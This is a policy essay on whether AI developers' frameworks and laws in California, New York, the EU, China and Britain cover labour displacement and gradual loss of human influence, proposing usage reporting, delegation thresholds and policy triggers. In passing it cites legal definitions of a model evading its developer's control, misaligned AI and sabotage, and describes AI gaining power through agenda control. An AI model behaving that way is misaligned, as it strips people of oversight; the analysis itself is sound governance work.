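Usage policies can cover some kinds of delegation that capability thresholds cannot. The version of Anthropic's usage policy that took effect in September 2025 treated insurance claims as a high-risk use. When the model's output went to consumers, the policy required a qualified professional to review a decision before it became final. This rule depends on how customers use a model, regardless of its capabilities. It is meant to protect people from bad decisions, though, and doesn't preserve jobs. An insurer might comply by having one reviewer approve a thousand decisions a day.

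Anthropic's research on societal impacts includes the Economic Index, and a council of economists helps it interpret the results. Amodei thinks companies should look after their own staff, first by finding them new roles and perhaps eventually by paying them long after they have stopped being economically useful. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. These private commitments are substantial, but they would do little for workers at other companies.

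OpenAI has concentrated on policy proposals. In an October 2025 workforce blueprint, it acknowledged that some jobs would disappear and addressed its ideas to policymakers, employers and labour organisations (OpenAI, 2025). *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (OpenAI, 2026), first released in April, went further and warned that "incremental policy updates won't be enough".

The most ambitious idea is a public wealth fund. Quartz's *OpenAI’s policy roadmap proposes ways to share AI wealth and support workers* reports that AI firms would provide the initial money, the fund would invest it in long-term assets, and Americans would eventually receive dividends even if they owned no shares in AI. This would give people an income without work, but they would still rely on the state's willingness to keep paying them, which is the weakness Kulveit saw in redistribution generally.

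OpenAI has also said that any higher taxes on capital gains or company profits should come with incentives for firms to keep and retrain workers, according to the trade publication CFO Dive. These would resemble existing tax credits for research. If a credit covered 10% of a $50,000 salary, the worker would cost the firm $45,000. That would be enough to save the job if the AI cost $47,000, but not if it cost $5,000. Such incentives could slow displacement at the margin, but they would have the least effect on jobs that AI could do most cheaply.

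OpenAI's June 2026 agenda treats frontier safety and jobs differently. It describes frontier safety mainly in terms of cyberattacks and weapons. OpenAI wants a federal agency to evaluate the most capable models and supports "enforceable accountability" for developers that fail in their duties. On jobs, it supports training, regional AI centres, help for small businesses adopting AI, and measures to make AI's effects on work more visible. It also promises to work on longer-term policies, including tax changes, a public wealth fund and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs. Most of the jobs policies would place duties on governments or employers. Several would also spread the use of AI, which could help individual workers while speeding up delegation to AI across the economy.

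A critic quoted in Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a ‘New Deal’* (2026) called OpenAI "the most interested party" in the debate and objected that it was helping to define its own constraints. But she agreed that governments were behind, because most still treated AI as a technology problem when it was a structural economic shift. OpenAI's proposals would be more convincing if it campaigned for a specific tax that it would have to pay.

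### Amodei's five risks and Anthropic's thresholds

Amodei published his essay on 26 January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than its warnings. Amodei asks readers to imagine that a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, suddenly appeared. He then lists five things a national security adviser should worry about. Anthropic rewrote its thresholds less than a month later, and they correspond to only some of these concerns.

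| Risk in Amodei's essay | Closest threshold in Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|
| AI systems act on hostile or misguided goals of their own | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings |
| Individuals or small groups use AI for mass destruction | Two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons |
| A government or company uses AI to seize power | Partly covered by automated research, which mentions the global balance of power and malicious insiders |
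| Mass unemployment or an extreme concentration of wealth | None |
| Indirect effects of very fast progress, such as people losing their sense of purpose | None, though automated research covers one cause of fast progress |

Economic disruption is the clearest gap, and Amodei takes it seriously. He accepts that earlier machines eventually left people better off. About 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, and when machines took over that work, people moved to factories and later to offices. He would "bet pretty strongly" against AI following the same course, because it is advancing faster, covers a much wider range of mental work, and would probably be good at the new jobs too. Developers also find and fix its weaknesses, often within months, so the gaps in what machines can do, which used to leave work for people, may not last. He conceded that AI was probably not yet displacing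 jobs when he wrote.

Amodei also worries that a few people will become rich enough to control government policy. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of American output in his day, a share that would be about $600 billion now. Amodei put Elon Musk's wealth at roughly $700 billion, before most of AI's economic effects had arrived. He describes ordinary citizens' loss of economic leverage as a kind of disempowerment. Amodei, who heads a leading AI company, therefore accepts a central part of the mechanism that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

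A reasonable explanation for the missing threshold is that crossing it would not trigger any safeguards. Thresholds call for safeguards on a model, but Amodei's remedies for economic disruption are better data, help for workers, philanthropy and taxes, none of which requires Anthropic to hold a model back.

The explanation is less satisfactory for Anthropic's Risk Reports, which could count the economic benefits that Amodei expects and leave out the disruption. As chief executive, he is well placed to change this, because under Anthropic's rules he and the officer in charge of the policy propose any revisions, and the board approves them.

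### Ways to divide the work

Shah and colleagues come closest to leaving structural risks to other institutions, with developers contributing better alignment techniques. This division of responsibility suits a company that can't see how its customers use its models, but it makes no use of what developers do know.

Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to build resilience through ordinary policymaking, and oppose extraordinary measures such as restricting what companies can release. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, points out that their objection doesn't extend to laws on present harms, including labour displacement. Narayanan also advises policymakers to promote the spread of AI. That makes sense if people keep supervising it, but it could be harmful if Kulveit and colleagues are right.

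OpenAI and Amodei want governments to make the main economic decisions, while companies publish data and propose policies. Amodei asks more of companies and wealthy individuals than OpenAI does in its agenda. He also wants government action to be as limited as possible, because regulation can backfire or impose costs on people who doubt the risks and may turn out to be right.

Kolt argues that regulators should compel developers to address harms that the market gives them little reason to prevent. Anthropic similarly thinks that, for catastrophic risks, outside bodies should eventually decide which developers must make a case for their systems' safety and whether that case is good enough. Its policy contains no such proposal for displacement.

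The arguments best support dividing responsibility between governments and developers. Governments should decide how to share the gains from AI and which decisions must stay with people, because only governments can make rules that bind everyone, and voters can remove them. Developers should have to disclose how customers use their models, and should be accountable for the defaults they set and the public powers they help governments automate.

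## Do existing laws and official codes cover these risks?

The laws that bind frontier AI developers mostly deal with the same sudden catastrophes as the companies' own frameworks. California's and New York's definitions of the danger leave out a gradual loss of work or influence. The European Union's definition could include some of that loss, but developers have considerable freedom to decide whether it does. China's official framework mentions falling demand for labour directly, but only as guidance. Older laws on employment, tax and competition already cover parts of the problem.

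### California's "single incident"

The frameworks that California's SB 53 requires must deal with "catastrophic risk", so the law's reach depends on how it defines that term. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to one of two outcomes. One is death or serious injury for more than 50 people, and the other is over $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property arising from a single incident". In that incident, the model must also do at least one of the following:

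- give expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

The "single incident" requirement almost certainly applies to deaths and injuries as well as property damage. The list of conduct depends on the same phrase, so if the phrase applied only to property damage, the law would cover any 50 deaths a model contributed to, regardless of how.

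Suppose a national insurer switched to AI and dismissed 25,000 claims handlers on the same day, each earning $50,000 a year. Together they would lose $1.25 billion in wages in the first year, which is above California's threshold, and a lawyer might call the switch a single incident. SB 53 still wouldn't apply, because processing claims is not on its list of conduct. Lost wages probably aren't lost property either. The law counts intangible property, but most American employers can dismiss staff at any time, so the handlers would struggle to show that they owned their future pay.

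If the same jobs disappeared at hundreds of firms over several years, the single-incident requirement would also exclude the harm. Removing that phrase would therefore not be enough for the law to cover displacement.

The legislature's findings in SB 53 describe catastrophic risks as coming from "malicious uses and malfunctions". These are essentially misuse and accidents, the two categories that Zwetsloot and Dafoe called incomplete in 2019. SB 53 also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", so it would not apply if a federal agency lawfully replaced most of its officials with AI.

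SB 53 also gives the state little information about delegation. Developers must publish a model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them, but not how many people use the model or which decisions they hand over to it. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers. This task doesn't include reviewing the definition of catastrophic risk, although the legislature could change that definition itself.

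Such a narrow definition is defensible. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and a court can far more easily decide whether a model helped someone make a weapon than whether it reduced people's influence.

### New York's two versions

New York's legislature passed a different definition in June 2025 and then replaced it. The governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

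The original bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), concerned "critical harm", defined as death or serious injury for at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage to "rights in money or property". It did not require the harm to come from a single incident, so harms could in principle have added up over time to reach these thresholds. It would also have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

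Even this version would not have covered displacement. The harm had to come from a weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it. Harm inflicted by another person counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was foreseeable, and the developer could reasonably have prevented the harm. An insurer that lawfully dismisses its staff commits no crime, so the dismissals would not have qualified, whatever the developer's role.

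The final version, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), drops the prohibition on deployment and adopts California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, but the shorter deadline makes no difference for harms that don't involve a reportable incident.

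New York's law leaves more room for later changes, however. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will publish a yearly report from 2028 and may recommend updates to any part of the Act. The office can also consider further reporting requirements that would "facilitate safety and transparency". It might try to use this power to collect figures on how customers use AI, but developers could object that the Act's purpose is to prevent catastrophes.

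### "The society as a whole" in European law

The European Union's AI Act starts from a much broader idea of harm. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which reproduces the Act's definitions, gives three elements of a "systemic risk":

- It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because they harm, or could foreseeably harm, people's health, safety or basic rights, public security or "the society as a whole".
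- It can spread at scale along the value chain, meaning the businesses that build on a model and their customers.

Unlike California's law, the EU's definition of systemic risk does not require a single incident, a listed crime or a minimum number of deaths. Mass displacement of workers and a loss of democratic influence would both affect society as a whole and could spread through thousands of businesses. The word "reach" in the definition also allows for how widely people use a model, which a capability threshold ignores.

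The first element is the difficulty, because high-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models, which keep improving. Suppose that only the best models of 2026 can handle insurance claims well. The risk to claims handlers would then be specific to high-impact capabilities. Suppose also that by 2028 dozens of cheaper models can do the same work, and most insurers use them. Displacement would be much greater, but it would no longer depend on the most advanced models, so on a strict reading the definition would no longer cover it.

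The chairs who led the drafting of the EU's code on these risks favour something close to the strict reading. In a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they call the link to the most advanced capabilities the core of the definition. They assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have to comply, and urged the Commission to enforce the rules only for risks specific to the frontier.

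However, their own code asks developers to consider risks such as discrimination and illegal content, which weaker models can also produce. Much of that list would be pointless if risks were excluded whenever an older model could cause them. A more workable reading is that advanced capabilities must make the risk substantially worse. Gradual disempowerment could meet that test, since AI that can replace people in nearly every role would presumably have to be very advanced.

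### What the Code of Practice requires

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary way to comply with them. A company that doesn't sign the code must meet its obligations under the Act by other means.

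Every signatory whose models pose systemic risk must assess four specified risks:

- **Weapons:** help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents.
- **Loss of control:** people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".
- **Cyber offence:** help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or important decision-makers.

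These risks are similar to those in the companies' own frameworks, and for the same reasons they don't include the risk that an institution gradually stops needing people.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. They first list possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code gives examples that they "will draw upon", including risks to critical infrastructure, public mental health, privacy, the environment, economic security and democratic processes, as well as risks from concentration of power. Signatories then analyse each possible risk and decide which are systemic risks from their model.

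These examples do not include labour. The closest is "economic security", which could mean the security of people's livelihoods. But European officials often use the phrase for issues such as a country's dependence on foreign suppliers, so a developer could read it either way.

The Code mentions human oversight as a possible source of risk rather than as something to preserve. Developers should consider the level of oversight, how many businesses and people use a model, and how the model interacts with other AI systems. A capability test would miss these facts about use, as the two-worlds example showed. The Code's recitals, which explain its principles, also call for signatories to take account of "current adoption rates" when identifying systemic risks.

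Loss of human influence is not on the list by name either. "Democratic processes" and "concentration of power" cover much of it, especially cases where a few owners and officials gain power over everyone else. They fit less well if power passes to institutions that no particular person controls.

Gradual disempowerment also has several of the features that the Code treats as making a risk more systemic. It grows with a model's capability and reach, it can set off other harms, and it may be impossible to reverse. It lacks two others, since it would not happen quickly and would involve many actors rather than a few. The Code requires none of these features, so a developer that took the scenario seriously could treat it as a systemic risk.

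A developer could easily avoid assessing these risks under the EU's Code of Practice, because it has to identify risks that come from its own model. If five developers supply insurers, each can attribute the resulting displacement to the market as a whole. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, which comments on an early draft of the Code, warned that an "entirely model-level context-agnostic approach" would handle some systemic risks badly. The final Code partly answers this criticism by referring to users and adoption, but developers still assess risks model by model.

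The final Code also allows lighter treatment of a model that is "similarly safe" to an earlier one, partly on the basis that it scores no higher on capability tests. A new model with the same scores at a tenth of the price could lead people to delegate far more to AI. A developer would have to consider that under a general condition that there are no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has increased.

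Some critics thought the code's drafters had narrowed what legislators agreed. The *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the European commissioner responsible for technology, objected to reinterpreting the Act through a code of practice. It warned that the most influential models could "deeply disrupt Europe's economy and democracy", especially as more businesses and people use them. Its examples, such as election manipulation and discrimination, were mostly misconduct by developers or users, but its argument about the Act's scope would also apply to slower harms.

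Without new legislation, the EU's AI Office could get signatories to at least consider displacement as a possible systemic risk. It would only have to tell them that displacement may be one, because they must take account of relevant information that the Office publishes or sends them.

Experts use the term "systemic risk" more broadly elsewhere. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the Code's working groups, also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*. The 2026 edition discusses only two systemic risks, effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. Experts nominated by governments and international organisations advised on the report, but it makes no policy recommendations.

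### How OpenAI turned these duties into a document

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet both Californian and European requirements, and its definitions draw on both. For example, its definition of loss of control takes the EU's wording and adds autonomous murder, assault, extortion and theft from California's list. Its definition of severe harm includes California's single-incident figures but is not limited to them.

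OpenAI states that its definition "currently addresses" four categories, the same four risks that the EU specifies. The definition does not mention labour, economic security or concentration of power. By contrast, the *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a sample document on METR's website, commits a developer to assess those four risks and to identify any other systemic risks that a model's capabilities create.

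That doesn't prove OpenAI ignored the wider list. For European purposes, the published document is only a summary, and the AI Office is entitled to an unredacted copy of the full version. OpenAI may have considered risks to economic security in the full framework and rejected them. But the public can't see its reasons, which makes it hard for unions or legislators to dispute them.

The document contains one trigger that depends on use. OpenAI will update its report on a model covered by the AI Act if the way people use the model materially increases risk, even if its capabilities haven't changed. This goes further than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, under which customers' growing reliance on a model would not normally prompt a new assessment. But OpenAI has only four categories of risk to assess, so it would probably update the report after a rise in cyberattacks and not after a rise in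 layoffs.

### European rules on particular uses

The EU protects human oversight more directly when it regulates how organisations use AI. The AI Act treats certain uses as high-risk, including recruiting and dismissing workers and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. Organisations must assign competent people to oversee high-risk systems, and the systems must be designed to help those people resist automation bias. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. DLA Piper gives 2 August 2026 as the original date for enforcing most of these requirements.

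The rules would apply to a ministry that let AI decide benefit claims, whatever the model's capabilities, but generally not to an insurer that used AI to decide claims for burst pipes. This is because the only insurance uses on the Act's list are risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance.

European data protection law may help the insurer's customers instead. It restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone, and where it permits them, the person can often ask for human intervention and contest the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice decided that a credit score could itself count as an automated decision if a lender relied on it heavily. An organisation therefore can't always avoid the law by having an employee approve whatever the machine recommends.

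These rules limit delegation, but they do so to protect the person affected by a particular decision. A ministry could comply by keeping a small team of reviewers and still dismiss most of its staff.

### Employment and dependence in China's framework

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 addresses labour displacement more openly than the American or European texts. TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee, released it on 15 September 2025, building on a 2024 edition, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

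The first edition referred only vaguely to changing views of employment. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the second warns that labour is losing value as a factor of production, causing "a significant decline in demand for traditional labor". This warning is close to the first step in Kulveit and colleagues' argument.

The framework also covers two kinds of dependence. It warns that relying on AI could weaken people's ability to learn, do research and create independently, which would make it harder for them to take work back from AI. It also warns that people may become emotionally dependent on products that imitate human interaction, and that this dependence can shape their behaviour (China Daily, 2025). The American laws contain nothing similar. The EU's Code comes closest, with its references to mental health and manipulation.

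But the framework is guidance rather than legislation, so naming a risk does not by itself oblige a developer to hold back a model. It also seems to address a different concern, since it presents changes in employment, childbirth and education as a challenge to the "traditional social order". A government can keep order while its citizens lose influence, and might find order easier to keep if it no longer needed their work. The framework is therefore better evidence that a state has noticed displacement than that it wants to protect people's power over the state.

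### British and American plans

On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand*, in which Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always remain in control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

"Human control" here could mean only control over AI systems, or something broader. Burnham's warning of a point at which AI improves itself without human direction suggests the narrow meaning. A compact limited to that would have the same gap as OpenAI's definition of loss of control, because people may be able to switch a system off and still be unable to do without it. A broader version would require people to keep the knowledge and authority to overrule AI in public decisions. The four announced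 subjects could accommodate the broader version but do not include employment.

In June, Burnham's predecessor had spoken more directly about the distribution of power, rejecting an approach to AI that might leave wealth and power "concentrated in fewer hands" (UK government, *Prime Minister’s speech at London Tech Week 2026*, 2026). Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) reports that Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill. Binding national rules may therefore take some time.

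The American government is unlikely to support strict obligations. On 19 November Donald Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026). The G20 works by consensus, so Britain may have to choose between a weak text that the United States accepts and a stronger one without its signature.

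In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the RAISE Act could face such a challenge. The order gives states a reason to avoid imposing ambitious new duties on developers. It is less of an obstacle to ordinary state laws on layoffs or taxation, which don't regulate AI models.

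### What labour, tax and competition law can already do

Governments can protect workers without first proving that a model is dangerous. US law generally requires employers with at least 100 employees to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, and New York asks employers whether automation contributed to the layoffs. In the EU, employers planning collective redundancies must consult workers' representatives, including on ways to avoid dismissals. German works councils can bring in an expert when they have to assess an employer's use of AI.

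These laws would give the 25,000 claims handlers time to organise and perhaps to negotiate. But the change researchers have found so far is that firms are hiring fewer young people. The laws would do very little about this, because an employer that leaves a vacancy unfilled has nobody to notify or consult.

Tax law applies whether a firm dismisses workers or never hires them, and at present it slightly favours replacing people with AI. An American employer pays 7.65% of most wages towards Social Security and Medicare, or $3,825 on a salary of $50,000, and pays no equivalent on an AI service. The worker pays the same amount. If ten million such jobs disappeared, these programmes would lose $76.5 billion a year. A legislature could reduce taxes on wages, raise them on profits or tax the use of AI, and it could adjust the rates as employment changed. These changes could share the gains and slow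 displacement somewhat, but they would not keep a person in charge of any particular decision.

Competition law deals with concentrated power. Authorities can block mergers between AI developers, punish a company that abuses a dominant position, and stop employers from conspiring to hold down wages. Such enforcement could prevent one developer from becoming indispensable to every insurer and ministry in a country.

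Antitrust law is of little use when markets are already competitive. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, insurers replace their staff with AI because their rivals do, and no one has to collude or dominate the market. More competition between AI developers would lower prices and might speed up this replacement. Antitrust law may also prevent developers from agreeing to slow down, as subscribers contend in their lawsuit against the largest American companies.

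### Coverage of each instrument

| Instrument | Legal force | Labour displacement | Delegation and human oversight | Loss of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | No | Only serious crimes, cyberattacks and evasion of control | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Binding from January 2027 | No | Same as California | No |
| EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk | Binding since August 2025 | Possibly, if specific to the most advanced capabilities | Possibly, on the same condition | Possibly, on the same condition |
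| EU Code of Practice, four specified risks | Voluntary way to comply with the Act | No | Loss of control over a model | Strategic manipulation only |
| EU Code of Practice, wider list | Same, but developers judge which risks qualify | Perhaps, as "economic security" | As a source of risk | Partly, as "democratic processes" and "concentration of power" |
| EU rules on high-risk uses and automated decisions | Binding, with dates that vary | Information for workers, but no protection of jobs | Yes, for certain decisions | Only through the right to contest some decisions |
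| China's Framework 2.0 | Guidance | Yes | Dependence on AI in learning, research and relationships | Concerned with social order more than citizens' power |
| Manchester Compact | Proposal | Not among the announced subjects | Yes | Depends on what "human control" comes to mean |
| Labour, tax and competition law | Binding, but varies by country | Notice of dismissals, and taxes to share the gains | Some consultation of workers | Concentrated market power |

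## Could a framework be changed to register these risks?

A company could fairly easily change its framework to register growing delegation to AI, by reporting how customers use its models. Getting anyone to act on those reports would be harder, because the most effective responses require government action.

Capability thresholds miss a gradual loss of human influence for five reasons. Developers mostly assess one model at a time, measure ability rather than use, look for malice and malfunction, often compare a release with what rivals already sell, and rely on safeguards that hardly affect lawful customers. Each of the four changes below, listed from smallest to largest, would remove some of these problems.

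### Reporting how customers use the models

Anthropic already publishes regular Risk Reports that cover all its deployed models. It could add a section on consequential uses, such as hiring, management, insurance and public administration, without changing any threshold.

The section would need to give more than a list of customers in each field. For public benefits, it could report how many agencies use the models, how many claims are involved, the share in which the model's answer took effect without anyone's approval, and how often staff changed the answer. An agency whose staff overrule the model in one claim out of ten is in a very different position from one whose staff haven't overruled it for a year.

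Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework (2026), a set of proposals for the American government, supports requiring AI companies, including Anthropic, to report how customers deploy their models and how this affects workers. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* presents this framework and a separate proposal for governing advanced models as addressing two parts of the same challenge. Adding a section on use to the Risk Reports would put economic and safety reporting in one place, and the reports' outside reviewers could question the figures.

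Confidentiality is an obstacle, because benefit and insurance claims contain medical and financial details that customers may not let a supplier read. *Who's in Charge?* partly avoided this problem by having AI models do the reading. But even a total can identify a customer. If a country has only one benefits agency, the total for benefit claims there reveals that agency's use of AI. Public bodies have a weak case for keeping this secret, so a developer could make publication a condition of their contracts, and it could combine the figures for private customers into larger groups. Customers would also have to report what their staff did with the AI's answers, since the developer usually can't see that.

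Disclosure would show how a company's models are used as well as what they can do, and it would cover both ordinary and malicious customers. The figures would combine use across the company's own models but exclude its rivals' models. Readers could see a change build up only if the company published the same figures each time. Disclosure would not change the company's safeguards.

### A threshold for delegation

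One row of Anthropic's table already depends partly on how heavily people rely on AI, but because it concerns sabotage, a developer can satisfy it by showing that the model is loyal. A row on delegation would have to apply to loyal models too. In the format of Anthropic's table, it might read:

- **Threshold:** AI settles most decisions of a kind that seriously affects people's lives or rights in a public body or essential service, and the organisation could not return those decisions to people within three months.
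- **The company's plan:** report the case, give the customer records from which staff can reconstruct each decision, and renew the contract only if the customer has tested a plan for working without the model.
- **Recommendation for the industry:** every developer requires such a plan, and the customer shows an outside body that it works.

The three-month condition is there because delegation does less lasting damage if people can reverse it. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) recommends that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which would require keeping enough expertise and institutional knowledge.

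An agency could calculate this. Suppose it decides 100,000 claims a month and a caseworker can decide 400. It would need 250 caseworkers to do the work without AI. If it has only 40 left, they could decide 16% of the claims, and the rest would have to wait. If training the other 210 took a year, the agency would fail the three-month condition, however well the model worked.

Crossing a delegation threshold need not be an emergency. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research, with less demanding safeguards, and a company could set graded delegation thresholds in the same way. It could also list these in a separate table from weapons thresholds, so that its staff don't come to see crossing a weapons threshold as routine.

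A usage threshold would cover lawful customers and stay fixed whatever rivals released. The contract conditions would also affect how customers used the model, which the present safeguards don't. But a usage threshold could miss customers that rely on several suppliers. If a ministry bought a third of its automated decisions from each of three developers, none of them would supply enough to cross a threshold of one half. Each developer could ask the ministry to declare its total reliance on AI, but the ministry could instead buy from a company that didn't ask.

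### Indicators held by a public body

A public body could collect figures from every developer and from the organisations that use their models. Anthropic acknowledges that one company's data is incomplete, and proposes a small government unit to track AI's effects in each sector, test whether institutions could withstand a shock, and flag early signs of trouble. *OpenAI lays out policy roadmap for US midterm elections* (Jones, 2026) reports that OpenAI has proposed a national tracker for productivity gains from technology. Both proposals mainly concern the economy, so they would reveal little about who makes decisions.

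Kulveit and colleagues also suggest tracking how much money AI systems spend without supervision, how large a role AI plays in lobbying and financial regulation, and how complex legislation has become, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand it. Some of these figures would be hard to interpret, because laws grow more complex for many reasons and a trading program can spend a great deal unsupervised while staying within limits its owners set.

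Measures of adoption also show how much AI does rather than how much power people have. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* therefore suggests combining them with other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in a given field.

Moon and Boudreaux offer a more formal approach in a RAND report. They describe decisions in terms of coalitions, groups whose agreement is enough to settle a matter. A coalition is minimal if the loss of any single member would take away that power.

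Suppose three officials decide benefit appeals by majority vote. Any two of them can settle an appeal, so there are three minimal coalitions, all of them human. If an AI system takes one of the seats, it belongs to two of the three minimal coalitions, but it still can't decide an appeal without a person's vote. If AI takes a second seat, the two systems can settle every appeal between them, even if the remaining official disagrees. AI's share of the seats rises steadily, from none to one third to two thirds, but it gains the power to decide without people only when it takes the second seat.

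AI can also gain power without a vote, by shaping which options reach the people who decide. Moon and Boudreaux call this agenda control. In the example, humans could keep all three seats while an AI system chose which appeals they heard. The approach is harder to apply inside a company, where most decisions involve no formal vote and somebody would have to judge who could have blocked them.

Whichever measures a public body chose, it should count decisions at the organisations that make them, because adding up developers' figures would count a claim twice if it passed through two companies' models. Developers' figures would still be a useful check, since auditors could investigate an agency that reported few automated decisions while its suppliers reported heavy use.

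Shared indicators would cover all developers' models, measure ordinary use and track changes in it from a fixed baseline. They would address every problem except the one with safeguards, since publishing a figure does not oblige anyone to respond.

### Triggers for a policy response

A government could decide in advance what it will do when an indicator passes a certain level. The response could be income support or mandatory human review, and developers could go on releasing models. Anthropic proposes something like this for American unemployment:

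| Unemployment | Some of the proposed responses |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for citizens, insurance for displaced workers who take lower-paid jobs, and tax credits for firms that retain and redeploy staff |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance, payments to people who have used it up, and rules or incentives to manage the pace of displacement |
| Above historical peaks | Lasting income support, possibly funded by new taxes on capital, consumption or AI use |

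At the 10% level, Anthropic would support government rules on how fast firms displace workers, provided the rules applied to everyone. Such rules would limit lawful use more directly than anything in its safety framework.

OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* proposes cash, training and wage insurance that would expand automatically if disruption from AI passed defined thresholds. OpenAI describes its ideas as early and exploratory.

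Tying income support to job losses caused by AI could exclude people who need it. Searchlight's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* welcomes adaptive support but objects to OpenAI's proposal for aid after "industry-specific displacement". It compares this with the restrictive eligibility rules of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a defunct American programme for workers who had lost their jobs to foreign trade. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* recommends strengthening ordinary unemployment insurance, which already exists in every state and can respond to many kinds of shock. This seems right for income support, since a dismissed claims handler needs money whether AI or a recession caused the dismissal. A rule requiring people to review AI decisions is different, because the government can't apply it without knowing which decisions AI makes.

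The unemployment rate can also miss displacement, because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. Suppose 95 people in a labour force of 100 have jobs and the other five are looking for one. AI eliminates six jobs, and the six people who held them give up looking for work. Employment has fallen by more than 6%, but unemployment has risen only from 5% to 5.3%, because five people are still looking for work in a labour force that is now 94. Anthropic therefore recommends also watching labour force participation, underemployment, wages and labour's share of national income.

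None of these figures measures influence. An unemployment trigger would not go off in a country that had full employment but let AI make every decision about its citizens' benefits.

Brookings (2026) sorts policies on AI and work into four groups, including "brakes", which restrain automation to gain time, and "buffers", which strengthen the safety net. Income support is a buffer that helps people after they have lost work. Mandatory human review is closer to a brake and, unlike income support, keeps people involved in decisions.

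A policy trigger can bind every lawful customer, which solves the problem with the companies' safeguards. It solves the other four problems only if the government ties it to a good shared indicator.

### An example: benefit decisions that nobody reviewed

Benefit decisions are a good place to try such an indicator, because they matter a great deal to the people they affect and the agency must record each one. The simplest version would be the share of decisions that took effect without a person examining them.

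In Sweden, the share of agency decisions that were automated was already very high before modern AI. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020) found that 13 agencies made 148 million decisions in 2019, on matters including taxes, benefits and learner's permits. Computers made 121 million of them, or 82%, without human involvement. None of the agencies used AI for this, and automated decisions had existed since the 1970s. Some automated decisions, such as raising everyone's child benefit by the amount the law prescribes, take no discretion away from officials.

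Norway's Nav also decides some applications for unemployment and parental benefits with no person involved. Kela, Finland's benefits agency, automates only matters it considers indisputable, using fixed rules rather than machine learning. It awards child benefit this way, but it can also automatically refuse social assistance if an applicant hasn't submitted bank statements.

A better indicator would therefore leave out fixed rules and favourable decisions, and measure the following:

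Unreviewed share = refusals, cuts and cancellations that an AI model decided and no person examined first ÷ all refusals, cuts and cancellations.

**Data source.** The figures would come from the agency's own case records. Kela already labels automated decisions, and its dataset *Decisions on benefit applications* has monthly figures from January 2018. An agency that labels automated decisions and publishes monthly figures could probably add the unreviewed share each month with little extra work and without releasing any personal data.

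**Levels, actions and responsible parties.** A legislature might choose the following, though the numbers here are invented:

| Unreviewed share | Action | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | Publish the figure every month | The agency |
| 10% to 25% | Test a sample of the decisions and report to parliament | The national audit office |
| Above 25% | Have staff examine enough cases to bring the share back to 25% | The minister, within 90 days |

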